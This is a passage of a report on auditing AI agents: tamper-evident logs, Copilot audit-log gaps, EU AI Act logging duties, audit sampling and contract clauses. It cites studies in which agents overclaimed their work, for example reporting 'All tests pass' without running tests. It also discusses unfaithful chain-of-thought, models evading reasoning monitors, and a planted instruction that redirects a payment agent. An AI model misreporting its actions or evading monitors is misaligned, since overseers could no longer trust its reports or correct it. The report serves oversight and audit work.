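| Tampering | Hash chain only | With batches | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
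| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone could not detect a change to the last event, because no later event existed to expose it. Adding batch fingerprints fixed this in the test, but someone who controlled the machine could recompute those too. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting whether someone deleted the latest events after a break-in requires a copy stored elsewhere.

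The overhead was small. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction. Publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For an agent that produces 10,000 events a day, the cheaper network would cost about 23 cents a day. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of events would be waiting for a checkpoint at any time.

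These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads and assumed transaction fees, with only 38 events from real agent runs. The researchers did not compare the recorder with a timestamp authority, and they concede that an authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties that have agreed on one. The hospital and its vendor could name one in their contract. A public blockchain is more useful to someone like the supplier, who has no contract with the vendor and has not agreed to any authority.

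Completeness is an explicit non-goal of the design, since the recorder cannot log an action that bypasses it.

### Why completeness needs a second record

Zhao proves that signing and chaining cannot show that a log is complete. If an agent sends two authorised emails and then a third, unauthorised one that it never logs, its log, signatures and checkpoints are identical to those it would have produced by sending only the first two. Anyone who reads only that log therefore cannot safely conclude that every email was authorised.

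Comparing an agent's log with a record kept by someone else can reveal missing entries. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four. The fourth is still hard to attribute, because a person could have used the agent's account. For the hospital's payments, the bank statement already provides a second record. A payment that appears only on the statement suggests a gap in the agent's log, and one that appears only in the log may never have happened.

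Dai and colleagues built a general check of an agent's record. They kept a separate ledger, outside the agent's software, of its traffic with the model and of the processes and files on the machine. The software could not avoid either of these points. A program then checked the ledger and the agent's own record against each other. On 84 runs, under rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records.

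Careful reading often misses alterations. In a set of 115 altered records, one AI model that read only the agent's record detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. A panel of human readers detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

The ledger's low rate of false alarms depended on well-written rules. On another set of records, the exemptions the researchers had chosen beforehand left 37 of 115 clean records flagged. The researchers reduced this to one only by adding exemptions after reading the records. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for weeks. The ledger recorded whether a process succeeded or failed but not all of its output, so a false account of the last tool's output could go unnoticed.

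Someone must also check the second writer's record. In the 84 runs, the ledger exactly matched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls. Comparing the two would have exposed an operator who rewrote the ledger, but few deployers can make a similar comparison. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

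Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest that future work could use special hardware to prove that the gateway handling tool calls ran a known, unmodified program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, though not impossible.

### Missing file accesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found a gap in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had opened the file. According to Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft rated the problem "important" and scheduled a full fix for August 17. It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, and told Korman on August 14 that it did not plan to inform customers.

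In an independent test, Office 365 for IT Pros found on August 22, 2025 that Copilot's audit log included file details again (*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, 2025). Another researcher had shown at a security conference in August 2024 that the log could omit these details, according to heise online's *AI assistant*, so customers' logs may have been incomplete for a year.

According to Korman, Microsoft first explained that customers had nothing to install, and later that the flaw was not "critical". The first reason makes sense for future records, but a fix cannot restore entries that the software never wrote, so it doesn't help a hospital that relied on the old log to show who had opened patient files. A hash chain over the log would have passed verification throughout, despite the missing entries. A second record might have exposed the gap, but the audit log lists files opened through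 Copilot as Copilot interactions rather than ordinary file accesses, so customers had no separate entry to compare.

Logging gaps can also return after they are fixed. Knowles (2026), working for the monitoring company Datadog, tested Microsoft's agent-building tool in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*. In August 2025, four kinds of administrative change left no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One was a change to an agent's own logging settings. All four were logged after Microsoft's fix in October, but by November two were no longer logged reliably. In March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the fault. A customer can run the same kind of test by making a harmless change, waiting a day and looking for the entry. Knowles's results suggest repeating the test regularly.

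### The agent's own account

Agents usually finish a run with a summary of what they did, but the evidence is against treating it as a record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then checked the agents' reports against their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file, even though reading one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. In a typical coding example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests in the session.

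Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text, often called a chain of thought, is the only part of a trace that seems to explain why the agent changed the supplier's bank details. Researchers ask whether it is faithful and whether it is monitorable. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if it accurately describes the computation inside the model, and as monitorable if an outsider can use it to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as the influence of a planted hint.

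Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers test it through behaviour. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Smyth and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models' explanations left out what had driven the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer and then justify it, the text may help the model compute without describing the computation, or the model may hide information in its choice of words.

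The 2026 findings are mixed, but they give investigators reason to be more cautious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden codes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found its newest model harder to monitor, though its reasoning remained readable. They also report that Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

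Agent Flight Recorder leaves an agent's reasoning out of the record because reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Excluding it seems too strict for an agent that handles payments. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI believes its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion had it been running.

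What an agent's reasoning includes is more useful evidence than what it omits. If the text before the 10:14 change repeats an instruction from the email's attachment, the hospital can open the attachment and check. Text that describes a routine update is only weak evidence against a planted instruction. The hospital could test for one better by running the same version of the agent many times in a sandbox, with and without the attachment, and comparing how often it changes the bank details. It can do this only if someone kept the attachment and the prompt, and if the provider still offers that version of the model.

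## What an auditor can establish from agent records

Suppose the hospital has records it can trust, and its board wants to look beyond a single payment. It asks an auditor whether the accounts agent follows the hospital's rules. How much the board can conclude from an answer of "no violations found" depends on which rule the auditor tested, which runs the reviewers read and how many violations they missed.

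### Setting the criterion

The auditor needs a rule precise enough that two people who read the same log entries would reach the same verdict. "The agent must handle bank details safely" is too vague. A better rule is "A member of staff must approve any change to a supplier's bank details before it takes effect, on a screen that shows the old and new account numbers." The auditor should also write down in advance which entries would prove compliance, to avoid being tempted later to accept whatever the log contains.

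A control can exist without operating, and it can operate without working. The €48,000 payment shows the difference:

| What the auditor checks | How | Result for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Read the rules and configuration in force at the time | Rule BANK-02 required a second person to approve the change |
| The control operated | Match the change to an earlier hold and approval | The software held the change and a clerk accepted it |
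| The control worked | Test whether it prevents the harm it is there to prevent | The clerk let a fraudulent change through |

A policy document is evidence only that a control exists. Logs are good evidence that it operated, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Three months without fraud might mean that clerks caught every forgery, or that nobody sent one. To find out, the hospital could send its clerks forged requests without warning and count the approvals. If they approved seven out of 20, the approval step would have operated every time and still missed about a third of the forgeries.

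### Defining the population and checking the log against it

Next, the auditor decides which runs the finding will cover. If the agent attempted 18,000 runs during a 90-day audit period, the population should include those that failed or that a permission check refused, not just completed payments. The auditor also needs the dates on which the vendor changed the model or the prompt, since good behaviour under one version is weak evidence of good behaviour under the next.

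Then the auditor tests whether the log covers that population by comparing it with records that other systems wrote. If the bank statement lists 2,412 payments under the agent's credentials and the log contains 2,405, the auditor should report the seven missing payments, and somebody should investigate each one. Runs in which the agent only read emails don't appear on the bank statement, but the model provider's usage bill gives a rough count of model calls. A large mismatch between that count and the log would suggest that whole runs are missing.

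If the vendor holds the log, the auditor should get a fingerprint of the full log before drawing the random numbers that select the sample. Otherwise, the vendor could learn which runs the auditor wants and alter them before handing them over.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly selected runs and find no violations. The true rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare events. If a share p of all runs broke the rule, the chance of drawing 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)^300. The auditor looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

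(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an auditor checks a sample of 300 runs and finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one sample in 20 would come out clean. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same bound. In a population of 18,000 runs, a 1% rate would mean about 180 violations, so an auditor could find a clean sample of 300 even when there are many violations.

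The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only 60%, the chance that a random run both breaks the rule and gets noticed is 0.6p:

(1 − 0.6p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099 / 0.6 ≈ 0.017

The bound rises to about 1.7%, or roughly 300 runs in the population. Larger samples bring both figures down, but slowly:

| Clean runs reviewed | Upper bound, perfect reviewers | Upper bound, reviewers who recognise 60% |
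|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

An auditor can estimate the recognition rate by planting known violations among the runs and counting how many the reviewers catch. The 60% used here is illustrative and may be too high. Human readers in experiments by Dai and colleagues detected 37% of altered records. That task was different and perhaps harder, but if reviewers caught only 37% of rule violations, the bound would rise to 2.7%.

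Other complications can also raise the 1% bound. If the vendor changed the prompt halfway through and the sample contains 150 runs from each version, the bound for each version is about 2%, even with perfect reviewers. If 2% of all runs are missing from the log, all of them could be violations, so the bound for the whole population rises to about 3%. A single violation in the sample would raise the original bound to about 1.6%.

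### Reviewing rare and severe actions

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events like the one that cost the hospital €48,000. Suppose three of the 18,000 runs contained a fraudulent change of bank details. A random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would most likely report, correctly, that the sample was clean and the violation rate was below 1%, even though the hospital had lost perhaps €144,000.

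The remedy is to review the dangerous actions separately. If the agent changed bank details 150 times in the 90 days, a random sample of 300 runs would contain only two or three of those changes. The auditor could review all 150 in less time than the sample takes. Reviewing them all removes the uncertainty from sampling, but reviewers can still miss a forgery. A second reader is of limited help because a convincing email is likely to fool both. Ringing the suppliers on a number from an old invoice is slower but far more reliable.

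Besides runs that changed bank details, an auditor might read every run in which the agent gained a permission, succeeded after a refusal or received an approval within a few seconds, as well as those just after a change of model. The auditor cannot generalize from these runs to the rest, because they were chosen for being unusual. The auditor still needs the random sample to estimate how often ordinary work goes wrong, and it may also reveal a type of violation that nobody thought to look for.

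### Judging and reporting

Two reviewers should judge each run independently and then compare verdicts. Frequent disagreement usually means the criterion is vague. Reviewers also need the option to find the record insufficient, and the auditor has to report those runs as a separate figure. If 12 of the 300 runs have no approval field and the rest comply, the sample's violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 4%. Counting the 12 as compliant would reward the vendor for keeping poor records.

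A sound finding might read: "Reviewers found no violations of BANK-02 in 300 randomly selected runs from a log of 18,000. Seven payments on the bank statement were missing from the log. A separate review of all 150 changes of bank details found three that the suppliers had not requested." A board can act on this finding. The evidence does not support the shorter statement that "the agent complies with the hospital's payment policy."

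### The AI Act's logging duties

The auditor may also have to check whether the agent complies with the law. The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*, part of an online guide to the Act). The logs must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use.

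Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. They are the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not generally require logs to record approvals or refusals, or to be tamper-evident. A provider could comply and still leave an auditor unable to answer most of the questions above.

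Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation.

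If a company keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum, an annual auditor will find half the year's records gone. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control. A deployer that cannot access the vendor's traces has no duty to keep them, and a model provider that stores the prompts may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

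- For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties start on December 2, 2027.
- For AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, they start on August 2, 2028.

The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that a provider can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Agent vendors often replace models and prompts, so disputes over what counts as a significant change seem likely.

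### Whether the duties reach the hospital

The hospital's accounts agent almost certainly falls outside these duties, even after 2027. It is not a safety component of a medical device or other regulated product, so Annex I does not cover it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses in Annex III as exhaustive. Classification under that annex depends on the purpose the provider intended for the system, and paying suppliers is not on the list.

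The nearest entry concerns systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Matching an invoice to an order involves no such decision. In one example, the European Commission's *Essential Services* places even a system that assesses companies' reimbursement claims outside this entry. Neither the size of the payments nor the clerk's approval changes this.

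The same page lists systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department as high-risk. The hospital could therefore be legally required to keep logs from its triage software but not, under these articles, logs from an agent that can send €48,000 to a fraudster. The Act focuses on health, safety and fundamental rights, so it leaves a gap for anyone relying on it to secure evidence about money. Accounting or data protection law may still require the hospital to keep some of the same records.

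The answer could change if the hospital gave the agent other work, such as sifting job applications, which would probably make it high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation can become a provider, with much heavier duties, by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or using a general-purpose tool for one. A vendor could not avoid the high-risk classification by dividing the task among several agents, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects authorities to use them as a benchmark.

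### The standard for AI logs

Since Article 12 leaves most of the detail open, technical standards will largely determine what a compliant log contains. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. According to its abstract on StandICT.eu, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. The standard is meant for use with a risk management system.

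ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 5, 2026, but Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that it was not yet finished. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, from an earlier drafting stage, lists June 14, 2027 as the European version's publication date. If that date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

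A companion standard, prEN 18229-1, connects this work to the Act. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), incorporates requirements from ISO/IEC 24970, sorts the events to log by the purposes in Article 12, and has sections on retention and log protection. According to Smith, the European standards in this programme are meant to create a presumption of conformity, so authorities would treat a provider who followed them as having met the corresponding legal requirements. The draft may still change and carries a warning against referring to it as a European Standard.

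The hospital's auditor could still take criteria from both drafts, since the European one is not limited to any sector. The hospital would have to agree on this with the vendor, because no law would require it for an accounts agent.

### What developers disclose

An auditor without access to a vendor's records has to rely on what the vendor publishes. Only four of the 30 agents in the latest AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues compiled for 2025, had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A safety report on the underlying model cannot replace these documents, because the tools, permissions and approval steps are part of the agent.

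The index also found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents and no evidence of independent testing for 23 (Liarokapis, 2026, *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap*). Some of these companies will have run tests and kept the results private. The AI Agent Index website reports that the researchers gave companies four weeks to respond with corrections, that 23% had responded by publication, and that companies provided substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

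Disclosure about the models underlying agents has recently worsened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what AI companies disclose about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. One of the major gaps was information about what happens after deployment, which is what an auditor of agents most needs.

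### Access and independence

An auditor needs permission or legal power to see more than published documents. The European Union's July amendments strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises some AI systems under the Act. The Office can order a company to give access to its systems, explain them and retain data, and it can appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

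These powers would be little help to the hospital. Cuatrecasas explains that the AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model, and systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The hospital's vendor built its agent on another company's model. The powers also exist to enforce the Act, and the accounts agent is not high-risk. The hospital's auditor will see the vendor's records only if the vendor agrees or the contract gives the hospital that right.

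Vendors usually set conditions on an auditor's access, and these can compromise an audit even if no one falsifies a record. If the vendor pays the auditor and selects which runs the auditor sees, the auditor might still reach the right conclusion, but a reader could not tell. The audit report should therefore disclose who paid for the audit, who chose the sample, which requests the vendor refused, and whether the vendor could block or edit the findings.

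An auditor also depends on employees to find and explain records. This became a public issue in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had earlier let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

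The researchers believe that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work and that the reasons it gave were pretexts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Wang's account that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

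OpenAI rejects this account. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called the matter a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

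OpenAI did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their reaction is evidence about OpenAI's reputation more than about what happened. Whichever account is true, the case could make other employees more guarded with auditors, because they do not know which disclosures could get them fired.

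The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would protect both the company and its employees, because either could cite them in a dispute over what was allowed. They would also be useful in much smaller audits. Before the hospital's auditor asks for the first log, the vendor should name a contact, confirm in writing what that person may hand over, and name someone else to ask if the contact refuses.

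## Contract clauses that secure records before purchase

A vendor is most likely to promise a named contact or a copy of its logs while it is still trying to win the sale.

### Why the buyer should ask before signing

Before it signs, the hospital can compare vendors and easily walk away. A year later, its clerks have moved to other work, the agent is connected to the inbox, the accounts software and the bank, and replacing it could take months. Such dependence weakens any buyer who wants better terms halfway through a contract. The Coalition for Government Procurement, whose members sell to the US government, raised the same problem in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. It warned that agencies might build AI systems so deeply into their work that switching would be slow and expensive, and argued that contractors should not have to pay for the switch.

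A buyer who asks for new terms after signing may also have to pay for them. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, lets its officers add new regulatory terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration" (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Consideration is something of value given in return for the other side's promise. After a loss, the hospital's position is even weaker, because the records it wants may show that the vendor owes it €48,000.

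Records are used at two points in a purchase, first as evidence for choosing a supplier. The hospital could give each shortlisted vendor a copy of its accounts inbox containing one forged email, let the agent run in a sandbox, and give the vendor two working days to hand over the record. Hospital staff would then try to work out from the record which rule applied, who approved the change and what the approver saw. If they can't do this after a sales demonstration, they are unlikely to manage it in a dispute. The tender could also include the questions on the Auditability Card, since a vendor that leaves one blank could lose the sale.

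The second requirement is that the vendor keep producing records during the contract. Otherwise, the vendor could switch off the detailed logging it used in the demonstration or start charging for it. A simple way to link the demonstration to the contract is to attach the sample record and require every later record to contain at least the same fields.

US defence buyers have recently adopted a similar two-stage approach to check AI for political neutrality and factual accuracy. Under guidance issued in October 2026, they are to use a vendor's documentation to assess compliance both before and after an award, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Contractors get 15 business days to answer a written notice of an apparent violation. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department has a contractual basis to act if the vendor doesn't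 fix the problem. A buyer could use the same method for logs.

### Log content, export and retention

A clause on log content has to list the events and fields the vendor must record, including refused and failed tool calls. If it requires only "appropriate logs", the vendor decides what to record, and the buyer may not discover what is missing until after an incident.

An export clause should set a format and a deadline. A vendor could satisfy a clause that only requires it to "provide logs" by sending a 900-page PDF three weeks later. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March, has better wording. It requires contractors to provide tools for exporting government data in open, machine-readable formats, structured so that another system can reconstruct the data and the relationships within it. For an agent's trace, the export would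 have to keep the identifiers that connect an email to the payment it caused.

A retention clause needs a period, a starting point and a way to stop deletion once a dispute begins. These clauses usually fail because the period ends before anyone notices the problem. Records can also be lost when the contract ends. GSA's March draft counted logs as government data and required contractors to delete all government data at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise in writing. A buyer who forgot to do so would have lost the logs it might need as evidence.

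### Audit rights and notice of changes

An audit clause should specify who may inspect, which records and premises they may see, how much notice the vendor gets and who pays. It should also let the auditor choose the sample. The right to audit is of little use if the vendor can reject any auditor it dislikes. Vendors often offer a security certificate instead of an audit. This may be enough for ordinary questions about data centres, but a certificate for the vendor's servers may not cover the agent.

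A clause requiring notice of model changes is harder to draft, because an agent's behaviour can also change when the vendor edits a prompt, adds a tool or raises a monitor's threshold. The clause should name these changes as well as a new model. It should also require the vendor to keep the old version's settings and prompt, and it should give the buyer time to test the new version and the right to end the contract if it performs worse.

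GSA's March draft required contractors to make a "reasonable effort" to give agencies access to a new model before removing the old one, for 30 days if the change was major or 15 if it was minor. Contractors also had to report certain harmful changes, such as weaker safety guardrails, within seven days of identifying them. The hospital's agent, at 200 runs a day, could complete 1,400 runs before a report was due. Because the deadline depends on the contractor identifying the change, a vendor that never tests its updates may never have to report one. A buyer can close this gap by requiring the vendor to run a fixed set of tests before each update and share the results.

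### Incident notice and cooperation

An incident clause has to define which events require notice, when the notice period starts, what the first notice must contain and who receives it on weekends. Vendors prefer the period to start once they have confirmed an incident, but buyers should want it to start when an incident is first suspected, because confirmation can take weeks and the agent may still be making payments. These contractual deadlines are separate from any set by law.

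The trigger should also cover incidents at other customers that use the same version of the agent. If the agent follows a planted instruction at a hotel on Monday, the hospital needs to know by Tuesday, even if its own accounts have not yet been affected. A clause limited to "incidents affecting the Customer" would not require the vendor to tell the hospital.

Early notice doesn't guarantee help with the investigation, so a separate cooperation clause should require the vendor to preserve evidence, name a technical contact, make staff available for interviews and rerun the old version of the agent in a sandbox. It should also specify who pays for that work. Cooperation clauses often fail because a confidentiality clause forbids the hospital to show the vendor's records to anyone else. The hospital could then know exactly why the payment was misdirected but be unable to explain it to the supplier,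 its insurer or its bank.

### Flow-down and remedies

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the hospital's terms on its own suppliers. The clause should specify which duties pass down and to whom, since a tool provider that never sees the hospital's data may need only a few. Passing duties down to the model provider can be difficult because the vendor has probably already accepted that provider's standard terms. A small vendor may sign the hospital's clause anyway and hope it is never tested. Before signing, the hospital should ask to see the terms on which the vendor can get records from the model provider.

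Remedies need to match the breach. If the hospital pays €15,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the hospital can recover at most €15,000 of its €48,000. Termination is a poor remedy for a missing log because both sides know the hospital won't give up its agent over one bad file. Suspension without charge, a reduced fee and a right to recover the cost of reconstructing events are easier to use.

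### A weak and a strong clause for the hospital

This clause would look respectable in a contract:

> The Vendor will maintain appropriate logs of the Service in line with industry standards and will provide reasonable access to them on request, subject to its confidentiality obligations.

After the €48,000 payment, the vendor could comply by sending a list of completed actions a month later. The list might leave out the clerk's approval, the old account number and the text of the email. If the hospital objected, it would have to persuade a court that industry standards required these details, but the formats proposed so far are mostly drafts by individual engineers.

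A stronger version is longer and less elegant. The figures are illustrative, and a lawyer would adapt them:

> (1) For every run, the Vendor shall record: the agent's identity and the event that started the run; the model and prompt versions; each input the agent read; each tool call with its full arguments and result, including refused and failed calls; and each authorisation or approval, with the rule applied, the person who decided and a copy of the screen that person saw. (2) The Vendor shall write each authorisation entry before the action takes place. Within five minutes of writing any entry, it shall deliver that entry, in JSON with each field documented, to a store that the Hospital controls. (3) The Vendor shall keep its own copy for 24 months. If the Hospital gives written notice of an incident or dispute, the Vendor shall keep all related records until the Hospital releases them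 in writing, even after this contract ends. (4) Within 24 hours of a written request, the Vendor shall provide any of these records that the Hospital lacks, including those its suppliers hold. The Hospital may share them with its auditors, insurers, banks and advisers, with public authorities, and with anyone the agent's action has affected, after removing unrelated personal data. (5) If the Vendor cannot provide a required record, the Hospital may suspend the agent without charge until the Vendor demonstrates that recording works. In any dispute about the action concerned, the parties shall presume that the record would have supported the Hospital's account unless the Vendor proves otherwise.

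The second paragraph is the most important. Once the entries are in the hospital's own store, the hospital can read them without the vendor's cooperation, and the vendor can't alter that copy. In the invented case, the entry for the new bank details would have arrived by 10:19, a minute before the money left, which is too little time for a person to react but enough for an automated check. The drawback is that the hospital must now protect another copy of its suppliers' correspondence.

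The fifth paragraph gives the vendor a reason to keep records that might embarrass it. Without such a term, losing a record could be cheaper for the vendor than producing it. A fixed daily charge for missing logs might have the same effect, but an Irish court could refuse to enforce the charge if it was a punishment rather than an estimate of the hospital's loss.

Even this clause can't secure records that never existed or that the model provider refuses to release. The vendor will probably object most to handing over inputs and prompt versions, since a prompt may contain much of what makes its product distinctive. The buyer and vendor could agree to have a third party hold the prompts and release them only after an incident.

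### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA's draft is a useful test of these principles because GSA has far more bargaining power as a buyer than a hospital does. The draft would have gone into every GSA contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it left undefined, and would have overridden the contractor's own commercial terms.

For systems that use reasoning, retrieval or agentic steps, the draft required an audit trail that summarised the steps from input to output. The summary had to include decision points, the reasons for sending work to one model rather than another, and the sources consulted, with links and excerpts. It did not expressly require approvals, refused actions or the full arguments of tool calls. A trail that read "updated supplier details; paid matching invoice" might have complied without giving either account number.

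The incident terms were much stricter. A contractor or its service provider had to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to the contracting officer and to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of discovering it. It then had to send daily updates until the incident was resolved. The first report had to cover the nature of the incident, the data at risk, the steps taken, a timeline and measures to prevent a repeat, as far as the contractor knew them.

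Contractors also had to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days "from a security incident". That starting point is a serious drafting error, which counting from the date of notice would have fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported that notice of the Australian portal intrusion took 84 days. GSA's clause did not govern that case, but under the same rule the duty to preserve logs could have ended just six days after notice.

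On request, the contractor had to supply documents on the system's decision logic, tests, known biases and limitations, but only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". That paragraph did not require the vendor to document how its approval step worked if it had never done so.

The draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every "service provider", defined as any entity that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed an AI system without being a party to the contract. If the hospital had bought under this clause, the agent's vendor would have been responsible for the model provider's compliance. Contractors also had to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider.

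The clause's remedies only partly covered these duties. The government could suspend use of the system until the contractor had dealt with performance issues. The only financial remedy in the clause, payment of the cost of removing the system, applied to breaches of its "unbiased AI principles", so a contractor that lost its logs would have faced only the general remedies in the rest of the contract. Individual orders could revise the terms on data rights, export and change notices if both sides agreed, but not those on audit trails and incidents.

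### Industry's objections and the June revision

The Coalition for Government Procurement argued that the draft would drive suppliers out of the federal market, reducing competition and raising prices. It said the incident terms duplicated existing duties and asked GSA to remove them, or at least to replace daily updates with periodic ones. It also objected that contractors using a commercial model often don't know when the provider changes it and can't compel the provider to disclose how the model works.

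The Coalition pointed out that agents can make dozens of tool calls and start other agents, and wrote that "some of this instrumentation simply does not exist yet for commercial AI products". This objection is only partly persuasive. Nobody can document exactly why a model produced each word, so a clause requiring it would be unenforceable. But recording tool calls is ordinary engineering, as the checkpoint that Nian and colleagues built shows. The objection about model providers is stronger, because better software can't give a vendor a contractual right it never obtained.

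GSA published a revised draft on June 17, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it applied only where a language model processed government data, and it exempted models built into common products such as word processors. It protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. Contractors would pay removal costs only if they received written notice and then failed to fix the problem, and GSA capped the amount. The draft replaced the single "service provider" role with four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own flow-down clause.

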